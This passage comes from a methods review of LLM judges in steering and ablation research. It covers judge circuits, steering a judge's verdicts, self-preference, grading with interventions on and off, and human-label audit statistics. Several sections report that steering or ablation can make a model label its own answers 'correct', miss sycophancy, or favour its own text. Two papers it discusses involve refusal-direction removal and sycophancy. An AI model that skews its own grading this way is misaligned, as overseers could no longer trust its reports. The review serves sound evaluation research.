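As the panel grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches $\rho$. On one of the three sets, averaging all 32 judges left 43.8% of the variance, which puts $\rho$ at about 0.42. Five judges would leave 54%, and an infinite number would leave 42%. By Li and colleagues' own extrapolation, the 32-judge panels had reached 94 to 96% of the limit for panels with the same overlap. The formula also leaves out any constant bias that the whole panel shares, which averaging does not reduce.

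Language inference is a hard case because people disagree about it, and judges' errors may overlap less when they decide whether a reply contains a refusal. Sycophancy seems closer to language inference, since the difference between being polite and giving in is a matter of degree. In either case, high agreement within a panel is poor evidence that the panel is right, because shared errors also produce agreement. This also applies to the three-model reference behind the DBG score.

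Choosing judges that differ from one another helps a panel somewhat. Li's group started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed at most two swaps. The best swaps replaced judges ranked between first and sixth for accuracy with ones ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. The panels' diversity, measured by how many directions their errors spread over, rose by 25 to 56%, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strongest judges had been making many of the same mistakes. But the search for swaps relied on human labels, so a researcher who uses a panel to avoid human labelling cannot run it.

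## What happens inside a model when it judges, and can an intervention alter the judge too?

If an intervention is left on during grading, its effect on the model's verdicts depends on how much the model relies on the altered components to grade. Researchers have only recently begun to trace and steer the computation that produces a verdict.

### Tracing a rating through the network

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circuit that produces a rating in five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 for the grammar of a sentence, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, the quality of a chatbot's response, and how positive a Yelp review is.

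The method uses pairs of prompts with the same wording and the same number of tokens but opposite right answers. One prompt might ask how acceptable a fluent sentence is, and its partner asks the same about a broken one. One member of the pair is the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt, and the clean prompt deserves the higher rating in half the pairs. The outcome is the expected rating,

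$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r),$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability the model gives to each rating as its next token. If 3 and 4 are equally likely, the expected rating is 3.5, so the measure registers shifts too small to change the printed number.

Feldhus and colleagues then scored every edge, meaning every connection through which one head or MLP feeds another. Patching edges one by one would take too long, as Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates for the grammar task alone. They estimated each edge's effect from a gradient instead, which gives the change in expected rating per unit of change at the receiving component:

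$$\text{Score}(S \to R) = m\,(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla R.$$

Here $S$ is the sender's activation and $\nabla R$ is the gradient at the receiver. The sign $m$ is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 otherwise, which stops the two halves of the dataset from cancelling. For example, if the sender's activation differs by (0.5, −0.2) between the prompts, the gradient is (2, 1), and $m$ is +1, the edge scores 0.8 rating points. An attention-weighted version of the formula covers edges between token positions.

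Because these scores are approximations, Feldhus and colleagues checked them by real patching. They started from the corrupted run, restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values, and measured what share of the gap in expected rating this recovered, using the same recovery ratio as in activation patching. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap. Restoring random edges recovered almost nothing.

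| Model and task | Edges restored | Median share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 25 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 50 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 100 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-27B, response quality | 5 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B, response quality | 200 | near 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yelp reviews | best result | about 0.40 |

Response quality is the closest of the five tasks to labelling a model's behaviour, and four of the five models had a small circuit for it.

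### A shared core with separate outputs

Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit by asking a different question about the same texts, such as "Is this sentence grammatically acceptable?" They call the edges shared by both circuits the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters, which turn the judgement into a number or a word. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit, and five only to the yes/no circuit.

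The researchers tested whether the shared core does anything besides judging by setting its components to zero and measuring the models' factual knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, but zeroing equally many random components lowered it to 20%. On this basis they describe the core as modular, although a 30-point loss is not a clean separation between judging and factual knowledge. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the core lowered accuracy from 79% to 18%, while zeroing random components lowered it only to 56%. Zeroing the three shared heads alone lowered that model's accuracy by 16 points, and its circuits for recalling facts overlapped with most of the core.

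So an ablation aimed at factual knowledge could easily alter the judge too in some models. This seems likely in Pandey's sycophancy experiment on Gemma-2-2B, since the zeroed heads also helped the model assess false statements. If the ablated model had then graded its own replies for wrongful agreement, it might have missed sycophancy in the arm where it was most common, and the measured rise would have been smaller.

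Ratings may be more fragile than yes/no verdicts. When Feldhus and colleagues disabled the core's edges in order of importance, yes/no verdicts held up much longer than ratings did, and entailment ratings often became less accurate after a single edge was disabled. Those were the most important edges, so an intervention aimed elsewhere may do less harm. Still, this is a reason to prefer a yes/no question if the intervention has to stay on during grading.

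### Why the answer format changes the verdict

The split between core and formatters is meant to explain why one model gives different verdicts on the same text. In an example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B rates two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. The contradiction is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale. On their account, the core computes one graded judgement, and the formatters convert it unreliably.

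To test this, they recorded the core's activations while a model gave one text in a pair a high rating. They then inserted those activations into a run where the same model was answering a categorical question about the other text and would not otherwise have answered "Yes". If the core carries the judgement, the answer should flip to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B it flipped in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks, and the model never printed "5" by mistake.

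Most other models did not behave this way. Of the 24 combinations of model and task, six flipped in more than 90% of cases and eleven in fewer than 10%. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that reject the transplanted pattern or spread it over three competing labels. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean the core's activity is specific to one format. The experiment can't easily refute their account, because the account explains flips by a shared core and failures to flip by a selective formatter.

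Steering also gave mixed support. A direction computed from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94, which suggests that the two tasks share a representation of "good". But a direction computed from yes/no similarity questions did not raise similarity ratings, and in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered them from 2.86 to 2.08. This fits poorly with the claim that the core doesn't depend on format.

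*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a judgement can stay the same when the verdict changes. The models answered maths and knowledge questions and then judged their own answers in a new prompt. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the instruction. They computed a difference-in-means direction $w$ between correct and incorrect answers, as marked by the benchmark, from the activations just before the verdict. This direction separated the two with an AUROC of 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?", but only 0.650 when "incorrect" replaced "correct".

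For each answer, Jang and colleagues then subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under another. The differences that recur across answers reflect the instruction, since the answer is the same. They collected these directions, usually about eight, in a matrix $E$ and removed them from $w$:

$$w' = (I - EE^{\top})\,w.$$

The cleaned direction reached 0.802 on the negated question. Finding $E$ requires no benchmark labels, although finding $w$ does. When a version of $w$ was fitted to the models' own yes/no verdicts, the cleaned direction still predicted the original verdict on answers where the negated question had produced the opposite judgement, with an AUROC of 0.953.

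The models' printed verdicts were less dependable. Their AUROC fell from 0.788 with the ordinary yes/no question to 0.665 with the negated one, and to 0.593 when "False" meant a correct answer. Researchers should therefore not treat "Did the model comply?" and "Did the model refuse?" as interchangeable questions for a judge. Asking directly about the behaviour, with "Yes" meaning that it occurred, avoids the reversals that lowered AUROC the most.

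In Jang's results, a direction fitted on a judge's own answers also worked on another model's answers to the same questions, coming within 0.009 AUROC of a direction fitted on those answers. This gives no sign of a separate mechanism for self-assessment, though, like Khullar's AUROC figures, it doesn't rule out a constant bonus for the judge's own work.

### Pushing the verdict while the text stays the same

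Jang and colleagues also steered the judge by adding the correct-versus-incorrect direction three quarters of the way through the network. They used strengths from −1 to +1, where one unit is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. The table shows how much the logit difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" answers changed per unit of steering, averaged over 14 model-dataset pairs.

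| Answer format | Real direction | Direction from shuffled labels | Random direction | Rise in "correct" verdicts from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes = correct, No = incorrect | 2.39 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 9.3 points |
| A = correct, B = incorrect | 1.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 4.3 points |
| B = correct, A = incorrect | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 2.7 points |

Steering moves the logits a lot but changes few verdicts, because the unsteered yes/no logit difference is usually far from zero. Going from −1 to +1 shifts that difference by about 4.8, so it flips only verdicts that start within about 2.4 of zero, which seems to have been true of roughly a tenth of the answers. The effect also depends on the layer. Nine tenths of the way through the network, the same direction pushed verdicts slightly the wrong way when B meant correct.

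Researchers often build a steering vector for truthfulness by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements. If someone steers a model with such a vector and leaves it on while the model marks its own answers, the model could label more of them "correct" even if the answers are no better.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tests steering on cues that should not affect a score, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. For three types of cue, the researchers found the direction in which the cue moves the judge's activations. Adding that direction while the judge read an answer without the cue lowered the score as the cue itself would. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score almost back to normal. Random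 directions of equal size had effects at least ten times smaller. A direction taken from a different cue moved the score 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random one, so a direction made for one cue can also change how the judge responds to another.

These experiments show how far steering can push a judge. The researchers chose the strength that moved the scores most while keeping at least 93% of outputs valid, so an ablation aimed at some other behaviour would probably affect the judge less. It could still have some effect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction shifted models' decisions on a task unrelated to refusal, and that expressed confidence changed in opposite directions in two model families.

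Random perturbations can be harmful too. Feldhus and colleagues replaced their steering vectors with random ones of the same length at every component of Gemma-3-12B's shared core. The average rating fell in all 20 runs that tested steering across tasks. For similarity, it fell from 3.44 to between 1.80 and 2.21. Jang's random direction, added at a single layer, had almost no effect. If a model grades itself with randomly chosen heads missing, the random-heads arm of an experiment could therefore have a damaged judge too. Comparing it with the main arm would then mix the difference in behaviour with two shifts in the judge, one in each arm.

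### Steering away self-preference

Steering might remove a judge's preference for its own text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. The reference was a majority vote of three other models, and the researchers checked 283 of the majority decisions by hand. They sorted Llama's choices into those that wrongly favoured its own summary, those that rightly favoured it and those that rightly favoured GPT-3.5's.

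They made four steering vectors. Two were difference-in-means directions between unbiased and biased choices, and two came from an optimisation that raised the probability of the unbiased choice. In each pair, one vector came from prompts that named the summaries' authors and the other from prompts that hid them. Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the wrong self-choices but also reversed many right ones. The last column applies the published rates to an invented set of 300 choices, 100 of each kind, of which the unsteered judge gets 200 right.

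| Method | Wrong self-choices reversed | Right self-choices reversed | Right choices of GPT-3.5 reversed | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Difference in means, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
| Optimised, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| Optimised, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |

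A vector that just made the judge pick the other model's summary would reverse every self-choice, right or wrong, and leave its other choices unchanged. The two difference-in-means vectors nearly do this. On this mix of cases, none of the four vectors makes the judge more accurate overall. Fine-tuning does, but its row may overstate its accuracy because Barzdukas and colleagues trained on all the examples of the three kinds.

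The researchers suggest that self-preference occupies several directions or is not linear. The vectors may also encode "choose the other one" and contain little about bias. The study covers only one judge and one kind of text, so it can't rule out either explanation. Either way, adding one vector in the middle layers overturned most of the judge's verdicts about its own work, even though the summaries stayed the same.

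### Grading the same transcripts with the intervention on and off

When a model grades its own replies with the intervention still active, the labels can change because the intervention altered the model's behaviour, its judging, or both. A researcher can separate these effects by saving replies generated with and without the intervention, then having the model grade each one twice in a fresh context, once with the intervention off and once with it on. The text is identical in both passes, so any difference in the labels comes from a change in judging.

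Write $L_{wg}$ for the share of replies labelled as cases, where $w$ is 1 if the intervention was on during writing and $g$ is 1 if it was on during grading. Then

$$L_{11} - L_{00} = (L_{10} - L_{00}) + (L_{11} - L_{10}).$$

The left side is the effect a self-grading experiment reports if the hook stays attached. The first bracket is the change in the replies as the unaltered judge labels them, and the second is the change in the judge's labels on the altered model's replies.

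Suppose an ablation lowers true sycophancy from 40% to 30% and the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60, while the false-positive rate stays at 0.05. The labelled rates would be as follows.

| | Graded with ablation off | Graded with ablation on |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the unaltered model | 39.0% | 27.0% |
| Replies from the ablated model | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The reported drop would be 17.5 points (39.0 to 21.5), with 8.5 points due to the change in the replies and 9 due to the change in the judge. The judge's shift is larger on the unaltered model's replies, at 12 points, because they contain more sycophancy to miss. A control that used only one set of replies would therefore give the wrong shift for the other.

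Because each reply has two verdicts, the researcher should count changes in both directions. If $b$ replies go from "case" to "not a case", $c$ go the other way and there are $n$ in total, the net shift is $(c-b)/n$, with standard error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

If 30 of 400 verdicts change one way and 6 change the other, the shift is −6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. A net shift of zero doesn't show that the ablation left the judge unaffected, since 20 changes each way would cancel out even though 40 verdicts had changed. The grading should be deterministic, or the researcher should run the unaltered judge twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. Replies that get no usable label from the ablated judge should be counted in a separate category.

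The judge's probability of answering "yes" is a more sensitive outcome than its verdict, as Jang's small changes in verdicts suggest. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a suitable analysis for experiments that vary the steering strength. Its researchers had models judge the same items at each strength $\alpha$ and, for the continuous outcomes, fitted a model of the form

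$$y_{i\alpha} = a_i + b\alpha + \varepsilon_{i\alpha},$$

where $a_i$ is a separate baseline for each item and $b$ is the average shift in the judgement per unit of steering. The control should use the same question and answer format as the main experiment. In Jang's data, a judge answering with letters would have looked much steadier than the same judge answering "Yes" or "No".

Switching the intervention off before grading keeps it from altering the judge, and takes no extra work when the grading happens in a fresh context. If the grading happens in the same conversation, the judge can still draw on values computed while the intervention was on, because models usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens. The researcher has to clear those stored results and process the conversation again. Comparing verdicts with the intervention on and off is most useful for existing results that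 were graded with it on, provided the replies were saved. This comparison needs no human labels, but without them it can't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right, or whether the unaltered judge can accurately grade an altered model's writing.

No published study appears to have run this proposed control in full. Jang and colleagues came closest by having models judge their own saved answers at several steering strengths, including zero. But the researchers steered along a direction chosen to shift verdicts, and an unaltered model had written all the answers. The effect of a typical ablation of sycophancy or refusal heads on the same model's verdicts on fixed text therefore remains unmeasured.

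## How is a judge checked against human labels?

When a model labels the same reply differently with an intervention on and off, someone has to read the reply to find out which label is right. Steering and ablation papers that audit their judge often report a single figure, such as 99% agreement. How informative that figure is depends on how the researchers defined the label, which outputs they sampled and what the annotators knew.

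### Writing the rubric

A rubric defines each label in writing and gives rules for borderline replies. One such rule can affect the result more than all the judge's mistakes. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave the Italian-English chat model Minerva-7B 124 pairs of prompts, each a risky request and a harmless near-copy, and counted how often the model treated both alike. It complied with both in 59 pairs and refused both in 43. In 23 of those 43, it declined the harmless prompt because it lacked information, such as real-time data. Davide and Collovà did not count those 23 as alike, which leaves 79 of 124 pairs, or 64%. Counting them would have given 82%.

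Researchers should settle such rules before anyone labels the audit sample, because afterwards they will know which rule favours their hypothesis. They can test a draft on a few dozen outputs from outside the sample, revise it, and then make no further changes.

A careful rubric can still leave some replies hard to classify. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) developed a way to remove the part of a steering vector that makes a model easier to jailbreak. To check that their method did not make models refuse harmless requests, they had GPT-4o sort replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Under the rubric, a reply that rejects a question for having no meaningful answer counts as compliance. One prompt asked how to get the birth certificate of "my neighbor Totoro", a film character. The model replied that it couldn't help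 with a fictional character's certificate but could help with a real person's. GPT-4o labeled this a partial refusal and the human annotator labeled it a full refusal, but it is arguably compliance under the rubric.

Refusals also come in several kinds. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models along eleven refusal-related directions, which raised refusal rates in much the same way but changed the style of the refusals. Some cited policy, some asked for missing context, and others gently deflected the request. If the rubric has only the word "refused", each annotator must decide whether a clarifying question counts. When an intervention produces more clarifying questions, its measured effect on the refusal rate will then depend on the annotator.

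The rubric also needs a label for replies that the intervention has made incoherent. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three outcomes: the reply lacks the target concept, it expresses the concept and still answers the prompt, or it no longer answers the prompt coherently.

Annotators should answer the same question as the judge, from the same text. The researcher should compare the annotators' labels with those used in the analysis, since the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's output can also introduce errors.

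### Choosing which outputs to read

An audit should cover every arm of the experiment, because a judge may label the unaltered model's replies correctly but mislabel the altered model's. Within an arm, a simple random sample estimates the judge's error rates directly, but it will contain few examples of a rare behaviour.

To read enough likely cases, a researcher can use a stratified sample, which divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and takes a set number from each. The sample then no longer has the same mix of outputs as the experimental arm. Suppose an arm has 2,000 replies and the judge labels 100 of them sycophantic. Annotators read all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 1,900. They confirm that 80 of the first group are sycophantic and find 4 sycophantic replies in the second that the judge missed.

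Straight from the sample, the judge's sensitivity would be 80/84, or 95%. But each audited reply in the second group stands for 19 replies in the arm, so the 4 missed cases stand for 76, and sensitivity is 80/156, or 51%. The false-positive rate changes as well, from 20/116 (17%) to 20/1,844 (1.1%). In general, if stratum $h$ has $N_h$ outputs and annotators read $n_h$ of them, each one gets the weight $w_i = N_h/n_h$, and

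$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, \hat y_i}{\sum_i w_i\, y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the gold label is "case" and $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the judge's label is.

The weights also magnify sampling error. If annotators find 4 missed cases among 100 of the judge's negatives, the 95% interval for the rate of missed cases runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and that uncertainty alone puts sensitivity between about 30% and 73%. In this example, the annotators would estimate sensitivity more precisely by reading fewer of the judge's positives and more of its negatives.

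Published test sets can also need careful interpretation. Joad and colleagues evaluated steering on 200 prompts: 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts that the unaltered model had refused, and 50 of each that it had answered. The unaltered model refuses half of the harmless prompts by design, which makes changes in either direction easy to see, but this rate is not an estimate of how often the model refuses harmless prompts in general.

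Fan and colleagues stratified their audit by model and steering method. Their dataset has 1.4 million outputs from three small models, steered with difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and with vectors from a trained classifier at 18. Outputs from the difference-in-means vectors therefore make up 71% of the dataset but only half of the audit sample. An agreement figure for the whole dataset would need to weight each method by its share of the outputs.

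A researcher with two judges can instead have people label only the replies on which the judges disagree. This finds mistakes efficiently and shows which judge is right more often in those cases. It can't give either judge's overall error rate, because nobody has checked the replies on which the judges agree.

### How many labels are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases in the audit, which may be far smaller than the number of replies. If 100 audited replies include only 10 true cases and the judge finds 8, sensitivity is 80%, but with a wide margin. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that behaves well in small samples, is

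$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$ it runs from 0.49 to 0.94, so the judge may miss half of the cases or almost none. The table shows how the interval narrows, and how many randomly sampled replies it would take if a tenth of all replies were cases.

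| True cases in the audit | Cases the judge finds | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 250 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 500 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 2,000 |

The false-positive rate is easier to estimate when cases are rare. The same 100 replies include 90 non-cases, and if the judge wrongly flags 5 of them, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.12.

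These counts apply to each arm separately. Fan and colleagues audited 600 outputs, but only 100 for each combination of model and method. On Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, classifier-derived vectors succeeded about 11% of the time, so a typical sample of 100 would include about 11 successes. The 600 outputs also average only four for each of the study's 150 target concepts.

Even if annotators check $n$ labels and find none wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 labels and 1% for 300. Davide and Collovà checked their keyword-based refusal detector by hand on a sample from each group and found no mistakes, but they note that the detector would miss a refusal phrased without any of the keywords.

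Replies to the same prompt also tend to share their difficulties, so ten replies to one prompt carry less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. If an audit takes $m$ replies per prompt, and the judge's errors on replies to the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 replies from 20 prompts and $\rho = 0.3$, the audit gives about as much information as 54 independent replies. Davide and Collovà faced the same problem in their main experiment, where 125 prompts came from 25 facts, so they ran their tests at the level of facts.

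### Keeping annotators blind

Annotators who know that an ambiguous reply comes from the ablated arm may read it the way the hypothesis predicts. If they can see the judge's verdict, they may go along with it when unsure, which inflates agreement. The usual remedy is to pool the replies from all arms, shuffle them, and remove anything that identifies the arm or the verdict.

Davide and Collovà checked a judge against human labels in an ablation experiment on planted falsehoods. When asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model Minerva tends to answer without correcting the premise. They collected 25 prompts on which the model went along with a falsehood even though they could still read the true name in its activations. They then removed the direction for the false name from the activations and had the model answer again. In three control arms, they instead removed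 a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the true name. Two people labelled the 50 outputs from the false-name and random arms without knowing which arm each output came from or how an automatic string check had judged it.

An annotator can still guess the arm from the text. Labels such as "unchanged" require comparing each answer with the original, and removing the false name changed 22 of the 25 answers, while removing a random direction changed 7. An annotator who saw two different answers could therefore have guessed which arm they came from. This probably did little harm here, since bias can't affect how an annotator labels an answer identical to the original.

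The judge should also not know which output came from the intervention. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used features found by a sparse autoencoder to steer models toward reasoning strategies such as backtracking. A sparse autoencoder is a network that decomposes activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Their judges decided whether a steered passage used the strategy more than an unsteered one. The researchers told the judges in the prompt that they were evaluating the success of an intervention, and labelled the passages "Before Intervention" and "After Intervention". A judge that tends to favour whichever passage comes second, or is marked "after", would report success even if steering did nothing.

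A researcher can measure how often the judge reports success when the model hasn't been altered by showing it sham pairs, which are two passages that the unaltered model generated with different random seeds, labeled "before" and "after". Another test is to swap the labels on real pairs. Neither test requires human annotators, but both work better if human annotators also see the same pairs without the labels.

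### Labelling twice

If only one person labels each reply, the audit can't separate the judge's errors from the annotator's. This matters most for rare behaviours. If 10% of replies show the behaviour, and the annotator mislabels 5% of those and 5% of the rest, then 9.5% of all replies will be correctly labelled as showing it and 4.5% will be wrongly labelled as showing it. A perfect judge would flag only the 9.5%, so its measured sensitivity would be 9.5/14, or 68%.

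A second annotator working independently will disagree with the first on most of these errors. If a third person resolves every disagreement correctly, the only wrong labels left are on replies that both annotators got wrong. If the annotators' errors are independent, that is 0.25% of replies, and the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 98%.

Researchers should calculate the annotators' agreement before the annotators discuss or reconcile their labels, because reconciliation removes the evidence of how hard the labelling was. Davide and Collovà report it this way. On the 25 outputs with the false name removed, one annotator counted 13 corrected answers, the other counted 11, and they agreed on 84% of outputs. Readers can use these figures to reconstruct the full two-by-two table of the annotators' labels.

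| | Second annotator: corrected | Second annotator: not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: corrected | 10 | 3 |
| First annotator: not corrected | 1 | 11 |

Chance agreement is 0.498, which gives the published kappa of 0.68. The final count after reconciliation was 11 corrections, but it could have been anywhere from 10 to 14, or 40% to 56% of the arm, depending on how the disputed answers were resolved. This does not change the main finding, because the random arm had no corrections. The exact success rate and the kappa are much less certain than that finding, and the kappa's approximate 95% interval runs from 0.4 to almost 1.

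Papers should also report agreement separately for each arm, because an easy control arm can make a rubric look more reliable than it is in the experimental arm. If the annotators agreed that nothing in the random arm was a correction, pooling the two arms would have raised kappa from 0.68 to 0.78 with the same four disagreements.

Finer labels were harder to apply consistently. On the five-level scale, the two annotators agreed on 68% of outputs, and the paper reports their kappa as 0.54 in one place and 0.45 in another. Davide and Collovà therefore base their claims on the two-way split between corrected and not corrected, and use the finer labels only to describe the outputs.

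For three or more annotators, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Fang and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.78.

### Four audits compared

Three of these papers used people to check a language-model judge. Davide and Collovà used human labels for the result itself and kept the string check only as a first filter.

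| Audit | Outputs people labelled | Annotators | Result | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kasneci | 250 random replies | One, with no mention of blinding | 248 matches with the judge | The judges of jailbreak success and steered behaviour |
| Fan and colleagues | 600 steered outputs, 100 per model and method | Three | Kappa of 0.83 with the judge | Differences between concepts and between steering strengths |
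| Fang and colleagues | 200 steered outputs beside unsteered ones, 40 per strategy | Three, with an alpha of 0.78 | 82% agreement with the judges | Which way the judges err, and how they label sham pairs |
| Davide and Collovà | 50 outputs from two arms | Two, blind to arm and automatic verdict | Kappa of 0.68 with each other | Two of the four arms |

The highest agreement figure is the least informative, because Li and Kasneci's 250 annotations test only GPT-4o's labels for false refusals, which were very rare. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B had a false refusal rate of 0.5% on one set of harmless prompts and 1.2% on the other. At 1.2%, a sample of 250 would contain about 3 refusals, and a judge that always answered "full compliance" would agree with the annotator on about 247. Even if GPT-4o caught all 3, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would start at 0.44. The actual sample may have contained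 more refusals, but the agreement figure doesn't show how many.

In both mismatches, GPT-4o chose partial refusal where the annotator chose full refusal. A partial refusal counts as half, so together they lower the estimated refusal rate by one reply in 250, or 0.4 percentage points. That error is not negligible, because replacing the original steering vectors with the corrected ones changed the two Qwen models' rates on the harder set of harmless prompts by between −0.6 and +1.6 points.

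The paper's main claims are that the corrected vectors make models harder to jailbreak and still produce the intended behaviour. The first claim relies on a separate judge of jailbreak success, and the second on GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as power-seeking. The refusal audit can't show that either measure is reliable, because a judge that easily recognises "I can't help with that" may be poor at rating power-seeking.

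Fang and colleagues' 82% is raw agreement, which looks weaker after correcting for chance. Their method succeeded in 76% of cases on one test set and 87% on the other. If the annotators and the judges each called 80% of the audited pairs successes, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa only 0.44. If each had called half of them successes, the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64. Agreement also ranged from 75% for planning to 85% for problem understanding and verification.

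The confusion matrix is missing. About 36 of the 200 labels didn't match the human labels. The true success rate in the sample would be 18 points lower than the judges' rate if all 36 were false successes, and 18 points higher if all 36 were missed successes. The sparse-autoencoder method beat ordinary steering vectors by about 15 points, so it matters which way the errors go and whether they affect both methods equally. A confusion matrix for each method would show both with just four counts, and would let other researchers correct the estimates for the judges' errors.

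Davide and Collovà's study had no human labels for the arms that removed an unrelated word or the true name. For those arms, the researchers relied on the string check, which found no corrections. They argue that the check can only overcount, because it accepts any answer containing the true name. In the false-name arm it did count more corrections than people did, 13 compared with 11. The argument is reasonable as long as a corrected answer has to contain the name in the expected form, since the check would miss a paraphrase.

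### High agreement on wrong labels

An audit can follow all of these steps and still overstate how well the judge agrees with people if it counts only the replies on which the annotators agree. This common shortcut drops the replies that people found hardest, which are likely to be hard for the judge as well. For example, if two people label 500 replies and agree on 430, the judge might match them on 413 of those, or 96%. If a third person then settles the other 70 and the judge matches only 40 of those labels, its agreement across all the replies is 453/500, or 91%.

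Dropping disputed replies is worse for a causal claim if the disputes cluster in one arm of the experiment. For example, an ablation that turns blunt refusals into vague deflections would produce many disputed replies in the ablated arm and few in the other, so dropping them would remove the replies that the ablation changed. A researcher can report the figure for undisputed replies, but only alongside the figure for all replies and the number of disputes in each arm.

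Reviewing only the replies on which two judges disagree has the opposite problem, because it misses the errors both judges make. With 2,000 replies and 200 disagreements, people might side with the first judge in 140 cases. The first judge would then have 60 errors, or 3% of replies, if it was right everywhere else. But if both judges were wrong on 5% of the 1,800 replies they agreed on, that adds 90 errors and brings the rate to 7.5%. Such shared errors are to be expected, given how much the errors of Li, Yu and Li's 32 judges overlapped. Reading a random 100 of the agreed replies would probably reveal some of them, and each one found would represent 18 among the 1,800.

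Annotators can also agree because they have all misunderstood a rule in the same way. Kappa measures how consistently they apply the rule, not whether they apply it correctly. If both annotators count every apology as sycophancy, they may agree almost perfectly, and a judge that makes the same mistake will appear accurate when checked against their labels.

A similar problem nearly went unnoticed in the Minerva study. One of its five labels, "no regression", was meant for answers that were already correct before the ablation, but annotators sometimes took it to mean that the answer had not got worse. A wrong answer that stayed wrong would also fit that reading, so two people could easily have agreed on the label and both been mistaken. Davide and Collovà renamed it "already correct" after the first round.

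More annotators won't fix a shared misreading of the rubric if they all work from the same ambiguous sentence. It helps to include some replies that the rubric's author has already labeled, and to ask annotators for a one-line reason for each label in part of the sample. If a rule turns out to be wrong, annotators should relabel every reply it could affect, including those they agreed on.

### Using a second model as the reviewer

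Researchers sometimes have a stronger model review the judge's labels, since human labels cost more. Fan and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, against both human annotators and the much stronger GPT-5.5 on their 600 outputs. The judge had a kappa of 0.83 with the humans and 0.74 with GPT-5.5, so it would have seemed less accurate if they had treated GPT-5.5 as the gold standard. GPT-5.5 may have been right in some of the extra disagreements, but only a careful human reading of those outputs could establish that.

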